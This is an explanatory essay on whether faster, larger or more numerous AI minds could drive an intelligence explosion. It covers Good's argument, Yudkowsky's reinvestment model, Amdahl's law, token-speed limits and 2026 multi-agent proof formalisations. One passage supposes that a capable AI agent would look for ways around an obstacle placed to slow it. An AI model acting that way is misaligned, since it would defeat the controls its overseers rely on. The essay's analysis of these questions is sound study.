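# Returns to thinking speed and memory in AI progress, and the case for an intelligence explosion

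## What is an intelligence explosion, and why might faster or larger minds cause one?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, each improvement helps to bring about the next, and progress speeds up until the systems far surpass humans. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. It has become a practical question because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an acceleration that would pack years of advances into months or less. The paper's co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Researchers disagree about whether such a loop is possible, and many reject the idea, according to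 *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

Most of the dispute is about returns, meaning how much output grows when an input grows. A mind that runs faster or holds more in memory at once can do more thinking in a month. It is much harder to say how much more AI research that extra thinking would produce, and how much further thinking the research would then make possible.

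### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His argument is short enough to set out in steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, as better machines designed better machines in their turn.
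5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need make.

The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reprinted the passage with two details that shorter quotations drop. Good added the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, also expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. That guess has held up better, since today's leading models are artificial neural networks.

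Later authors dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if every machine in the series designs a better one, his premises don't determine how much better it is or how long the design takes. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the successor manages a gain of 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker, yet the series never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that even full automation of AI research need not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if the self-improvement loop has to wait for something it cannot produce itself.

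Good also assumed more than his conclusion needs. The ability that matters is the ability to improve AI, and an AI system might reach it well before it surpassed people at everything else. A machine could be excellent at computer science, which would help it improve AI, and still be poor at charming people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated this with natural selection, which produced human intelligence even though it has no foresight and cannot write a paper on algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration confined to the skills of AI research could leave most of the economy much as it was.

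### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) turned Good's claim into a question of quantity. Someone uses their thinking to make a better thinker, by giving it more computing power, faster hardware or improved algorithms, and the better thinker then works on the next round. Whether the process keeps going depends on how much improvement each round produces. Yudkowsky calls this unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. The philosopher David Chalmers had already stated a similar condition, the "proportionality thesis", which says that a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved designer can design.

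Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show why a small difference in that return could decide the outcome. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. The reaction dies out if k stays below 1 and grows for as long as k stays above 1. After 500 rounds, a thousand neutrons would dwindle to about seven if k were 0.99, but grow to about 145,000 if k were 1.01.

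On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time. At each step the neutron level rose and then flattened. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would keep rising. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

The pile also shows that the speed of growth depends on the time between generations as well as on k. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so the pile could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, had been enough on their own to give the same k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than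 a thousand times as fast as it did.

In AI, the counterpart to the neutron's delay is the generation time, the calendar time between one AI system and the improved system it helps to build. It depends on what the AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data behind the next model, and the main delay is the time needed to train it, about three months. In the second loop, AI improves chip designs, which take many months to manufacture in useful numbers. In the third, AI helps to build more chip factories, which takes years. The loops can also combine, so software progress that is too weak to sustain itself alone might do so if chips also become better and more plentiful.

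Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and the comparison breaks down in places. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate beforehand which layer of bricks would take the pile past k = 1, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Unlike uranium, which cannot resist an absorbing rod, a capable agent will look for ways around an obstacle. Fermi could also hold k steady by leaving the rod in place, whereas the return on AI research may fall as researchers use up the easy improvements, which would make an explosion less likely.

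Yudkowsky sketches three futures, according to the value of k:

- **k below 1, the "intelligence fizzle".** Most search problems grow exponentially, so each further step costs many times the computing power of the last, and the gains from reinvestment soon shrink to almost nothing. Engineers might build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann and find that millions of copies achieved only a little more than one.
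- **k slightly above 1, the "intelligence combustion".** The world economy has reinvested its discoveries for generations and has grown roughly exponentially, and on this view AI joins that process without changing its character. Growth climbs gradually as AI takes on more of the world's thinking, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to every year, as the economist Robin Hanson predicted.
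- **k far above 1 with short rounds, the "intelligence explosion".** People have never been able to spend their discoveries on larger brains or faster neurons, and an AI system could do the equivalent. It would rewrite its own software or take over more of the hardware that already exists, and so would gain a great deal before anyone had time to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky expects something like the explosion. He bases much of his case on human evolution, where he sees no sign that each gain in intelligence took longer than the one before, though he concedes that this is hard to quantify. He also warns that placing the three futures on a single spectrum reduces several independent quantities to one number. Minds have at least four quantities that could multiply, compared with only one in the nuclear pile.

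### Four ways for thinking power to grow

A mind or group of minds can gain thinking power through speed, size, numbers and better methods. Speed means serial speed, which is how many steps of thought, each depending on the result of the one before, a mind can complete in a given period of calendar time. Size mainly means working memory, which is how much a mind can hold and use at once while working on a problem. Numbers means copies working in parallel. Methods are the procedures a mind uses to turn a given amount of computation into answers.

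Yudkowsky examines the returns on each of the four separately, because a large return on one doesn't guarantee a large return on another. For instance, the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. The four also make one another more useful. A better method increases the benefit of extra hardware, and a method that is useless on a tiny machine can work very well on a large one.

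The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. Speed and numbers correspond directly to the first two forms, and better methods are the most obvious route to the third. Working memory has no form of its own. Extra memory may act like speed when it only saves a mind from looking things up again, and like quality when a problem has too many interlocking parts for a mind with less memory to grasp.

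Grace illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the small task of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. A group has to divide the task and spend time communicating, and a single fast mind doesn't. However, it may be much easier to make more copies of a mind than to speed one up.

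Bostrom holds that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but could eventually reach the same capabilities, because each could work out how to build the others. A merely faster mind could therefore cause an intelligence explosion by using its extra time to invent better methods. Vinge had earlier given a reason to doubt this, asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. If it would not, then speed helps only a mind that is already good enough to make progress on the problem, and the case for an explosion through speed depends on AI systems being that good at AI research.

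### How developers make and use a present-day model

These models are neural networks, layers of simple computing units with adjustable connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and much of making a model is finding good weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, describes the stages of a model's development.

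Developers first collect and clean data such as text, images and computer code. In pre-training, they feed the data to the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output misses its target. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the network with selected examples and with rewards for good answers, such as a proof or program that passes a check. Training compute is the number of calculations all this takes. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less training compute, and a method that needs half as much doubles algorithmic efficiency.

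Researchers find better recipes largely by trying them. They train smaller models or run short trials, compare the results, and keep what works for the next large run. The computing used for these experiments is called experimental compute, and it is a large expense. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

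Running a trained model is called inference. Inference compute produces the model's answers and any reasoning it writes out first. The safety report gives a riddle whose solution is a coffee bean. A model that replied immediately answered with a sugar cube, while one that first wrote down several candidates and compared them found the right answer. During inference, a model can take into account only a limited amount of text, its context window, which is the closest thing it has to working memory. With tools such as a web browser and a place to keep notes, the same model can work as an agent, carrying out a long task with little supervision.

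AI systems can grow in all four ways. Faster chips and more efficient software increase speed, longer context windows provide more working memory, and better algorithms and data serve as better methods. Copying a system takes almost no design effort, since the same weights can run on many chips at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands. Each gain in efficiency would then enlarge this workforce without new chips, and the larger workforce would look for further gains.

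To suggest how much that could matter, Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case. If there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This makes it plausible that research effort limits progress today. But ten times more effort might not speed progress up by as much as ten times less would slow it down, because something else may become the limit. Chan and colleagues list several possible limits: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time, such as training runs.

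### Four meanings of acceleration

People who say that AI will accelerate AI progress may mean any of four things. The invented figures below illustrate each one for a technology whose performance has been doubling every twelve months. In every case, outside inputs such as people, chips and data stay as they are.

| Pattern | Months taken by four successive doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
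| One-off speed-up | 6, 12, 12, 12 | Progress jumps ahead by six months, then returns to its old pace |
| Steady faster growth | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Progress runs at twice the old pace and stays there |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 6, 3, 2, 1.5 | Each doubling comes sooner than the last, but performance is finite at every date |
| Growth without bound | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | Infinitely many doublings fit into twelve months |

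Handing research over to AI could produce the one-off speed-up by itself. Davidson and colleagues expect a burst of progress when AI first takes over the work, after which the pace may fall back if the feedback loop is weak. For the pace to keep rising, each doubling of research input has to bring more than one doubling of output. Progress that speeds up only because companies buy more chips every year doesn't count as self-sustaining. Even self-sustaining acceleration may not last, since the returns can fall as it proceeds. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback in 2026 is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is growing stronger.

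Authors use "intelligence explosion" for different rows of the table. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for growth without bound. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) requires a sustained acceleration but treats reaching infinity in finite time as another reasonable definition; in its model, the two occur under the same conditions. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold and allow an explosion without continuing acceleration if the change from human to AI researchers makes progress fast enough. Even without further acceleration, a pace ten times the present one would fit a decade of advances into a year.

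People can use a model that reaches infinity without believing that the real quantity will. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports the usual reading, that the infinite value marks the point where the model breaks down and is not a prediction about the world. The paper also gives a cautionary example. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this type of curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date.

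## How much more research would a mind do if it only thought faster?

Speed is the simplest of the four ways thinking power can grow, because the mind's memory, knowledge and methods stay the same. A team of researchers who thought ten times faster would do ten months of thinking in one month. They would also do ten months of research in that month if research were only thinking, which is roughly true of pure mathematics but clearly false of particle physics.

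### Serial causal depth

Yudkowsky considers time the most obvious difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first, though natural selection may also have changed people a little, as the economic historian Gregory Clark has argued. As an economic resource, time is the opportunity for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor needed someone else to have discovered electricity and told them about it. He calls this resource serial causal depth, meaning how long a chain of events can grow when each event depends on the one before.

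Adding people does little to shorten such a chain. Yudkowsky sees a sign of this in the chip maker Intel, which spent about 17 per cent of its sales on research and development. Intel could have doubled its research staff, though not easily, to bring out new chips twice as fast, but it had not done so. He infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on others its researchers had not yet made. If all the useful discoveries had been one step away, twice the staff could have made them in half the time. This is weak evidence, because a company may have other reasons not to double its staff. Carl Shulman, commenting on Yudkowsky's draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

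Brains have little serial depth. A neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second, and in 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard drew from this a "hundred-step rule", which says that anything a person does in about a second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. The visual cortex contains billions of neurons, so it may well perform billions of operations in that second, but it has to do nearly all of them in parallel.

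A computer processor has the opposite design. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor performs about 10¹⁴ operations a day, one after another. A conversation that ran without a pause for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would reach about 10¹² remarks. At a hundred steps a second, a brain would need more than 30,000 years to match one day of the processor's steps.

That ratio greatly exaggerates how fast an AI system thinks. One processor step does very little, such as a single multiplication, and a large neural network needs a vast number of steps to produce one word. Yudkowsky came to expect less from fast hardware. At seventeen, he used to ask what would happen if computing speed doubled every eighteen months and computers did the research. Ray Solomonoff had published a model in 1985 that addressed much the same question. By 2013, Yudkowsky thought hardware speed was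 unlikely to be a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion, because the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004 and an AI system would have quicker ways to improve than waiting for new chips. He still thought a large one-time gain in speed was very plausible, because the first AI systems would probably use far more steps than necessary for each thought, and better algorithms could remove the unnecessary ones.

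### Ten times faster, or ten times as many?

Economists often assume that the pace of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power, λ (lambda). If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they make progress less than twice as fast, because the extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results.

If λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast. Researchers who each work ten times faster make progress ten times as fast, as long as nothing else holds them up. λ doesn't reduce this second figure because the faster group wastes the same share of its effort on duplicated work as before, so it does ten years of research in one. Matching that with headcount alone would take a hundred times as many people.

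*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. In the calculation, λ is 0.6, and progress rises only with the square root of thinking power because experiments matter as well. The 30 copies then multiply the pace of software progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), about 2.8, and the 30-fold speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, about 5.5, for a combined factor of roughly 15. These figures rest on guessed parameters, and the multipliers in the paper's simulations range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

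Yudkowsky's evidence that λ is well below 1 is mostly his impression of history. He doubts that science changed the world more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were far more scientists in the later period. He concludes that an extra decade is worth much more than extra people, but concedes that he knows most fields only very distantly.

He also cites a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team", which more than fifty thousand people joined at some point. About five thousand of them voted on a typical move, with four young chess stars to coordinate them. The team played far better than its best members could have done alone, so numbers did help. Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves. (He was reading the team's discussion forum during the game, which, as Yudkowsky admits, weakens the example a good deal.)

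For AI systems, the advantage of speed over numbers depends on why adding people helps so little. If discoveries must build on earlier ones, copies of an AI system will hinder one another just as people do. But many of the losses in human research may come from limits specific to humans. Each scientist needs years of schooling and can pass on an idea only by speaking or writing. The World Team couldn't copy its best player's skill into the other members, but AI systems can copy skills. Yudkowsky thinks the most plausible explanations for the poor scaling of science lie in human institutions. In that case, λ would be higher for AI systems than for people, and speed would have less of an advantage over numbers.

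So far, AI agents have coordination problems of their own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday tasks for simulated users, such as placing a group order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody, and some teams stalled as they grew. This may be partly because the agents served people who wanted different things, which would matter less in a research team with a single goal. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel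 will make AI dramatically more capable.

### When thinking is only part of the work

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent thinking and 50 spent waiting, perhaps for an experiment to finish. If thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes 5 days, but the waiting still takes 50. The project then takes 55 days, which is only about 1.8 times faster. If thinking had taken 90 of the 100 days, the new total would be 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3 times.

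In general, if thinking makes up a share *s* of calendar time and becomes *k* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large *k* becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of calendar time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
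| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

This changes the comparison with extra researchers. With λ at 0.5, ten times as many people gave 3.2 times the pace. Making the existing people ten times faster beats that only if thinking takes up more than about 76 per cent of the time. Even this comparison favours the larger team, because it ignores that the team might need ten times the equipment. Repeated gains in speed also save less and less time. In the project that was half waiting, the first tenfold gain saved 45 days, and a second would save only four and a half.

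The benefit of faster thinking varies enormously between fields. Yudkowsky treats theoretical mathematics as limited almost entirely by how fast mathematicians think. At the other extreme, particle physicists wait for accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would only be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Between these extremes, he argues that researchers are the limit in most fields, because most laboratories close overnight so that their staff can sleep, and nobody would leave the equipment idle for so long if it were what held the work back.

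The argument holds for researchers at their present speed. If a laboratory's staff thought a hundred times faster, they would soon be waiting for their instruments. Yudkowsky replies that people would then invest in faster instruments, and that fast thinkers would learn more from the data they already had. But he accepts that building an instrument takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm. In AI research, the corresponding delays come from experiments and training runs, and researchers disagree about how much these delays matter.

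The formula also assumes that a researcher does nothing useful while waiting. A fast thinker could switch between several projects and finish more of them a year, even though each one would take almost as long as before. That helps a company that wants many small improvements, but it helps much less when each project depends on the result of the last.

### The fast dog

All of this assumes that the mind can already do the work, and Vinge's very fast dog could not. The computer scientist Toby Walsh uses the same example to argue against the idea of a technological singularity. In his view, speed alone does not bring intelligence, and a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

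A thought experiment by Yudkowsky makes the point clearer, although he uses it for another purpose. Some people will probably never understand linear algebra. Suppose one of them were immortal, never got bored, and had an endless paper tape. In principle, this person could carry out by hand every step of a computer simulation of John von Neumann. The tape would then hold von Neumann's thoughts on linear algebra, but the person writing on it still wouldn't understand the subject. Unlimited time lets even a modest mind carry out almost any computation, but it doesn't provide the concepts that mind would need to understand the computation or to think of running it.

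Chess is an awkward example for Walsh, though. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining some 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov, on Yudkowsky's estimate, considered about two moves a second. Deep Blue had little that anyone would call insight, but it had a procedure for searching through moves and scoring the results, which worked better the more positions it covered. The dog has no such procedure, so extra time doesn't help it. The benefit of thinking faster therefore depends on whether a mind already has a method that gets closer to the answer with every further step.

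Unlike a dog, current AI systems can do at least some research. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before their release, and AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis has produced new mathematics.

A weaker form of the objection still holds. A system may be able to do most of the tasks in a research project but be poor at a few, such as choosing which question is worth asking. Running it faster speeds up only the tasks it can do. People still do the rest at human speed, so that time counts as waiting in the formula above. If a tenth of the calendar time needs human judgement, even instant thinking everywhere else makes the project only ten times faster. If the system makes those choices itself and makes them badly, running it faster only gets it to dead ends sooner.

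### How fast models run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, or about 5 tokens a second, and an ordinary typist at 40 words a minute produces just under one token a second.

In a large experiment that Anthropic ran in 2026, 1,000 AI agents spent 28.7 hours writing a mathematical proof that a computer could check (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Together they produced about two billion tokens, or roughly 19 tokens a second for each agent. That is about twenty times the typist's speed and nearly four times the reader's. This average includes any time when an agent was waiting for a file to be checked or had nothing to do, so the agents must have been faster than this while they were writing.

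However, token counts are a poor measure of thinking speed. People write down very little of what they think, whereas a language model does much of its reasoning in written tokens. The number of tokens it uses for each thought therefore matters as much as the number it produces per second. If a better model reaches the same conclusion in a third of the tokens, it is in effect three times as fast, even on the same chips and at the same number of tokens per second. Yudkowsky expected this kind of gain from better algorithms.

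Two limits keep the token rate down. First, a model generates text one token at a time and can't start on a token until it has settled the one before, except when it uses methods that guess several tokens ahead and check them together. Second, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, so its speed is limited by how fast it can read them, which is called memory bandwidth. If the weights needed for one token take up 100 gigabytes and the chip can read 8 terabytes a second, it can read them at most 80 times a second. Without guessing ahead, a single stream of text can't run faster than 80 tokens a second, however quickly the chip does the arithmetic.

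Splitting the model across eight chips would in principle raise the ceiling to 640, since each chip would fetch an eighth of the weights. But the chips have to exchange partial results at every layer, and those exchanges don't get shorter with more chips. Past some point they take up most of the time, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

Running a model faster also means serving fewer users on the same hardware. Once a chip has fetched the model's weights, it can use them to produce the next token for many users at once. Larger batches make each token cheaper because more users share each fetch, but each user's text arrives more slowly. A company can offer faster text by running smaller batches and charging more.

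Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, generates text up to 30 per cent faster than its predecessor. An optional fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary mode and costs twice as much per token, at $80 rather than $40 per million output tokens. An agent writing continuously in fast mode therefore costs up to five times as much per hour, and the same money would pay for up to five agents at ordinary speed.

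The better purchase depends on λ. Five agents give 5^λ times the pace of one, which is 2.2 at λ = 0.5 and 2.6 at λ = 0.6. The fast agent gives at most 2.5. The two options break even at a λ of about 0.57, close to the 0.6 assumed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* So at late-2026 prices, speed has no clear advantage over copies for a buyer with a fixed budget. Speed is worth more per unit, but it costs more and, unlike copies, soon reaches a limit. A company with plenty of money and little time would still want both.

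### Two enormous proofs in a few weeks

Faster thinking should help most in mathematics, because there are no instruments to wait for. Two projects in 2026 show how much calendar time AI agents can save there. Both were formalisations, which means rewriting a known proof in a programming language, in this case Lean, so that a computer can check every step. This is slow work for people because the formal version has to spell out all the steps that a human reader would skip as obvious, and it can rely only on the small part of mathematics that somebody has already formalised.

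Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Anthropic notes that people expected formalising the proof to take years. One mathematician holds a five-year grant to do it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In August 2026, dozens of agents running one of Anthropic's Claude models finished the formalisation in about eleven days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher occasionally told them what to do next but wrote none of the mathematics.

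The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. Groups are the mathematical objects that describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks unchanged, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all the finite ones. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totalling some 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a complete formal version, 43.1 million lines long. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. Knies's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* reports that a team under Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research needed more than six years to formalise only the first major step, the Feit–Thompson theorem.

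These comparisons with human projects are rough. Gonthier's team had to build much of its own groundwork, while the Fermat agents could use Mathlib, Lean's large library of formal mathematics, and files adapted from earlier human attempts at the theorem. The agents' work is also less polished, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that Mathlib would not accept it in its present form.

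The saving in the August run came from both speed and the number of agents. Anthropic doesn't give an exact count of agents, but if there were fifty, eleven days of calendar time amounted to 550 agent-days, or about a year and a half. A single agent at the same speed would have needed that long. Compared with a five-year human project, then, running fifty agents at once accounts for a factor of fifty, and speed and everything else together for a factor of only about three. The advantage per worker is larger than that, because the human project involves several people. On the same assumption, the group theory project took 1,200 agent-days, a little over three years. Without many agents working at once, neither project would have been finished in weeks.

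Anthropic's later experiment, the one with 1,000 agents, went back to the same theorem, so it allows a closer comparison.

| | August 2026 run | Repeat, published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Calendar time | about 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Tokens per second, whole team | about 6,300 | about 19,000 |
| Tokens per second, each agent | about 130, if there were 50 | about 19 |

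The repeat was about nine times faster. It needed only a third of the tokens, and the team wrote three times as many tokens per second. The team's higher output came entirely from having more agents, since the average agent wrote much less per second than before. If the first team had fifty members, the second had twenty times as many but produced only three times as much text per second.

The saving in tokens has several possible causes, and the experiment can't separate them. Martin and colleagues used a newer model and gave the agents 47 lemmas (minor theorems used as stepping stones) already proved in the first run, along with a list of 60 statements to prove. The agents' finished proof was also a seventh as long as the original. But the agents worked without a researcher to steer them and without the specialised software the first team had used.

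That software, a platform called Prove2Me, let many agents make progress together. In Anthropic's first attempts at the theorem, the agents started well but then lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. Prove2Me solved this by keeping what DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind it, describes as a unified tree of statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and any other agent could look up which statements were ready to work on. The later team managed with a shared database, one lead agent and 999 helpers. Hardware was also a constraint. When Anthropic tried running 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

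Some work in the August run also went much faster than estimated. On the tenth day, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that the project had estimated at "weeks". On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, and the agents finished it by that evening. But the agents had made these estimates themselves, so the gap partly reflects bad forecasting. The two-hour step went quickly mainly because the agent had already written the hard part, without realising it, in an earlier proof.

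A proof is about as clear a case of serial depth as there is, since every theorem rests on others, but the agents didn't have to work through it in order. Wiles's argument was already known, so an agent could write down a statement from deep inside it, assume it was true, and prove what followed while other agents were still working on the statement itself. By the ninth day the agents had proved all sixteen steps of one part of the argument on the assumption of a foundational result that no agent had yet proved. When they proved the last open statement, at ten in the evening on 17 August, the proofs of everything that depended on it, including Fermat's Last Theorem, were complete within seconds.

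Wiles had no such plan to follow. After a reviewer found a gap in his proof in 1993, Wiles spent a year on it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he saw that an approach he had discarded earlier would fill the gap. Until then, nobody could have listed 60 statements and divided them among a thousand helpers. AI research is more like Wiles's year than the eleven days in August, because researchers seldom know which method will work until they have tried it. Copies should therefore help less in AI research than they did in these two projects, and speed should help more, until researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

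## What would a larger working memory add?

A larger working memory may let a mind follow lines of thought that it otherwise couldn't, while greater speed lets it finish the same line of thought sooner. Some problems make sense only to someone who sees many interacting parts together. For example, if a program fails only when five settings have particular values, a programmer can inspect the settings one at a time, however quickly, and find nothing wrong with any of them.

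Most people run into the limit of working memory when they do mental arithmetic. Floyd, in *You Only Hold Four Thoughts*, suggests multiplying 47 by 83 without a pen. The partial products are 3,760 and 141, and many people forget one number while working out another. Floyd cites the psychologist Nelson Cowan's estimate that people can hold three to five things in mind at once, fewer than the seven given in older textbooks. Psychologists call these things chunks, and a chunk can be a single digit or a whole familiar idea. The limit therefore applies to the number of chunks and much less to the amount of information in them.

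### From four items to forty

A mind that holds n items in working memory and compares each with every other has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider. Four items make 6 pairs and forty make 780, so ten times the memory covers 130 times as many pairs.

That alone doesn't let the larger mind think anything new. A person with a pen can write down all forty items and study them four at a time. Each set of four contains 6 pairs, and 130 well-chosen sets cover all 780. So a small memory slows the study of pairs, and a fast enough mind could make up the lost time.

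Larger combinations are harder to discover. Imagine a lamp with five switches that lights when an odd number of them are on. Someone who can see only four of the switches, whichever four they are, learns nothing about whether the lamp will light. If they already suspect the rule, they can check it with almost no memory, by going through the switches one at a time and remembering only whether the number on so far is odd or even. But if they don't suspect it, looking at fewer than five gives them no hint that the five belong together, and if the five are among forty switches, there are 658,008 possible groups of five.

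In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects digital minds to hold far more in working memory than the four or five chunks that people manage. They might then grasp intuitively some relationships that people can only work out by slow calculation. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, starts from hardware trends. Computers have lately gained power mostly by adding parallel processors, which does little for a task whose steps must follow one another. But as the computer scientist John Gustafson observed, extra processors can solve a larger problem in the same time. Sotala suggests that for a mind this might mean a larger working memory, with more trains of thought running at once and more considerations behind each decision.

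In a 1999 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky described most of his own thinking as relating two concrete objects. He counted this as taking four places in short-term memory, one each for the two objects, the relation and the thinking itself. On that count, a single relation fills a typical person's working memory. He has since been cautious about how much size is worth, and in 2013 called it a kind of investment about which he knew "relatively little".

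His discussion of Kasparov's game against the World Team does suggest why many small memories don't add up to a large one. He estimates that the five thousand voters together had about 10¹⁸ connections between neurons, against Kasparov's 10¹⁴. But no player could analyse a position, copy the resulting state of mind into a hundred others, and merge what they all found. The players had to put their thoughts into words, and each reader had to work to reconstruct them. Copies of a language model have less of this problem, since they can all load the same text.

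The online essay *Draft/WIP* predicts that people can build only scientific theories that never require them to hold more than four to ten chunks in mind at once. The upper figure is an admitted guess at how far writing things down can raise the limit. If the prediction is right, there could be true theories that no human scientist can build.

People can partly make up for a limited working memory by making bigger chunks. An engineer designing a car can treat the engine as one item with a certain weight and power, and forget the pistons. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that such abstraction lets people reason about very complex systems, because they need to keep only the high-level behaviour in mind. This works for cars, but it works less well when the details inside one chunk affect the details inside another. Somebody also has to find the right chunks first. For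 example, three of the lamp's switches can become the single note "odd", but only after someone discovers that oddness is what matters.

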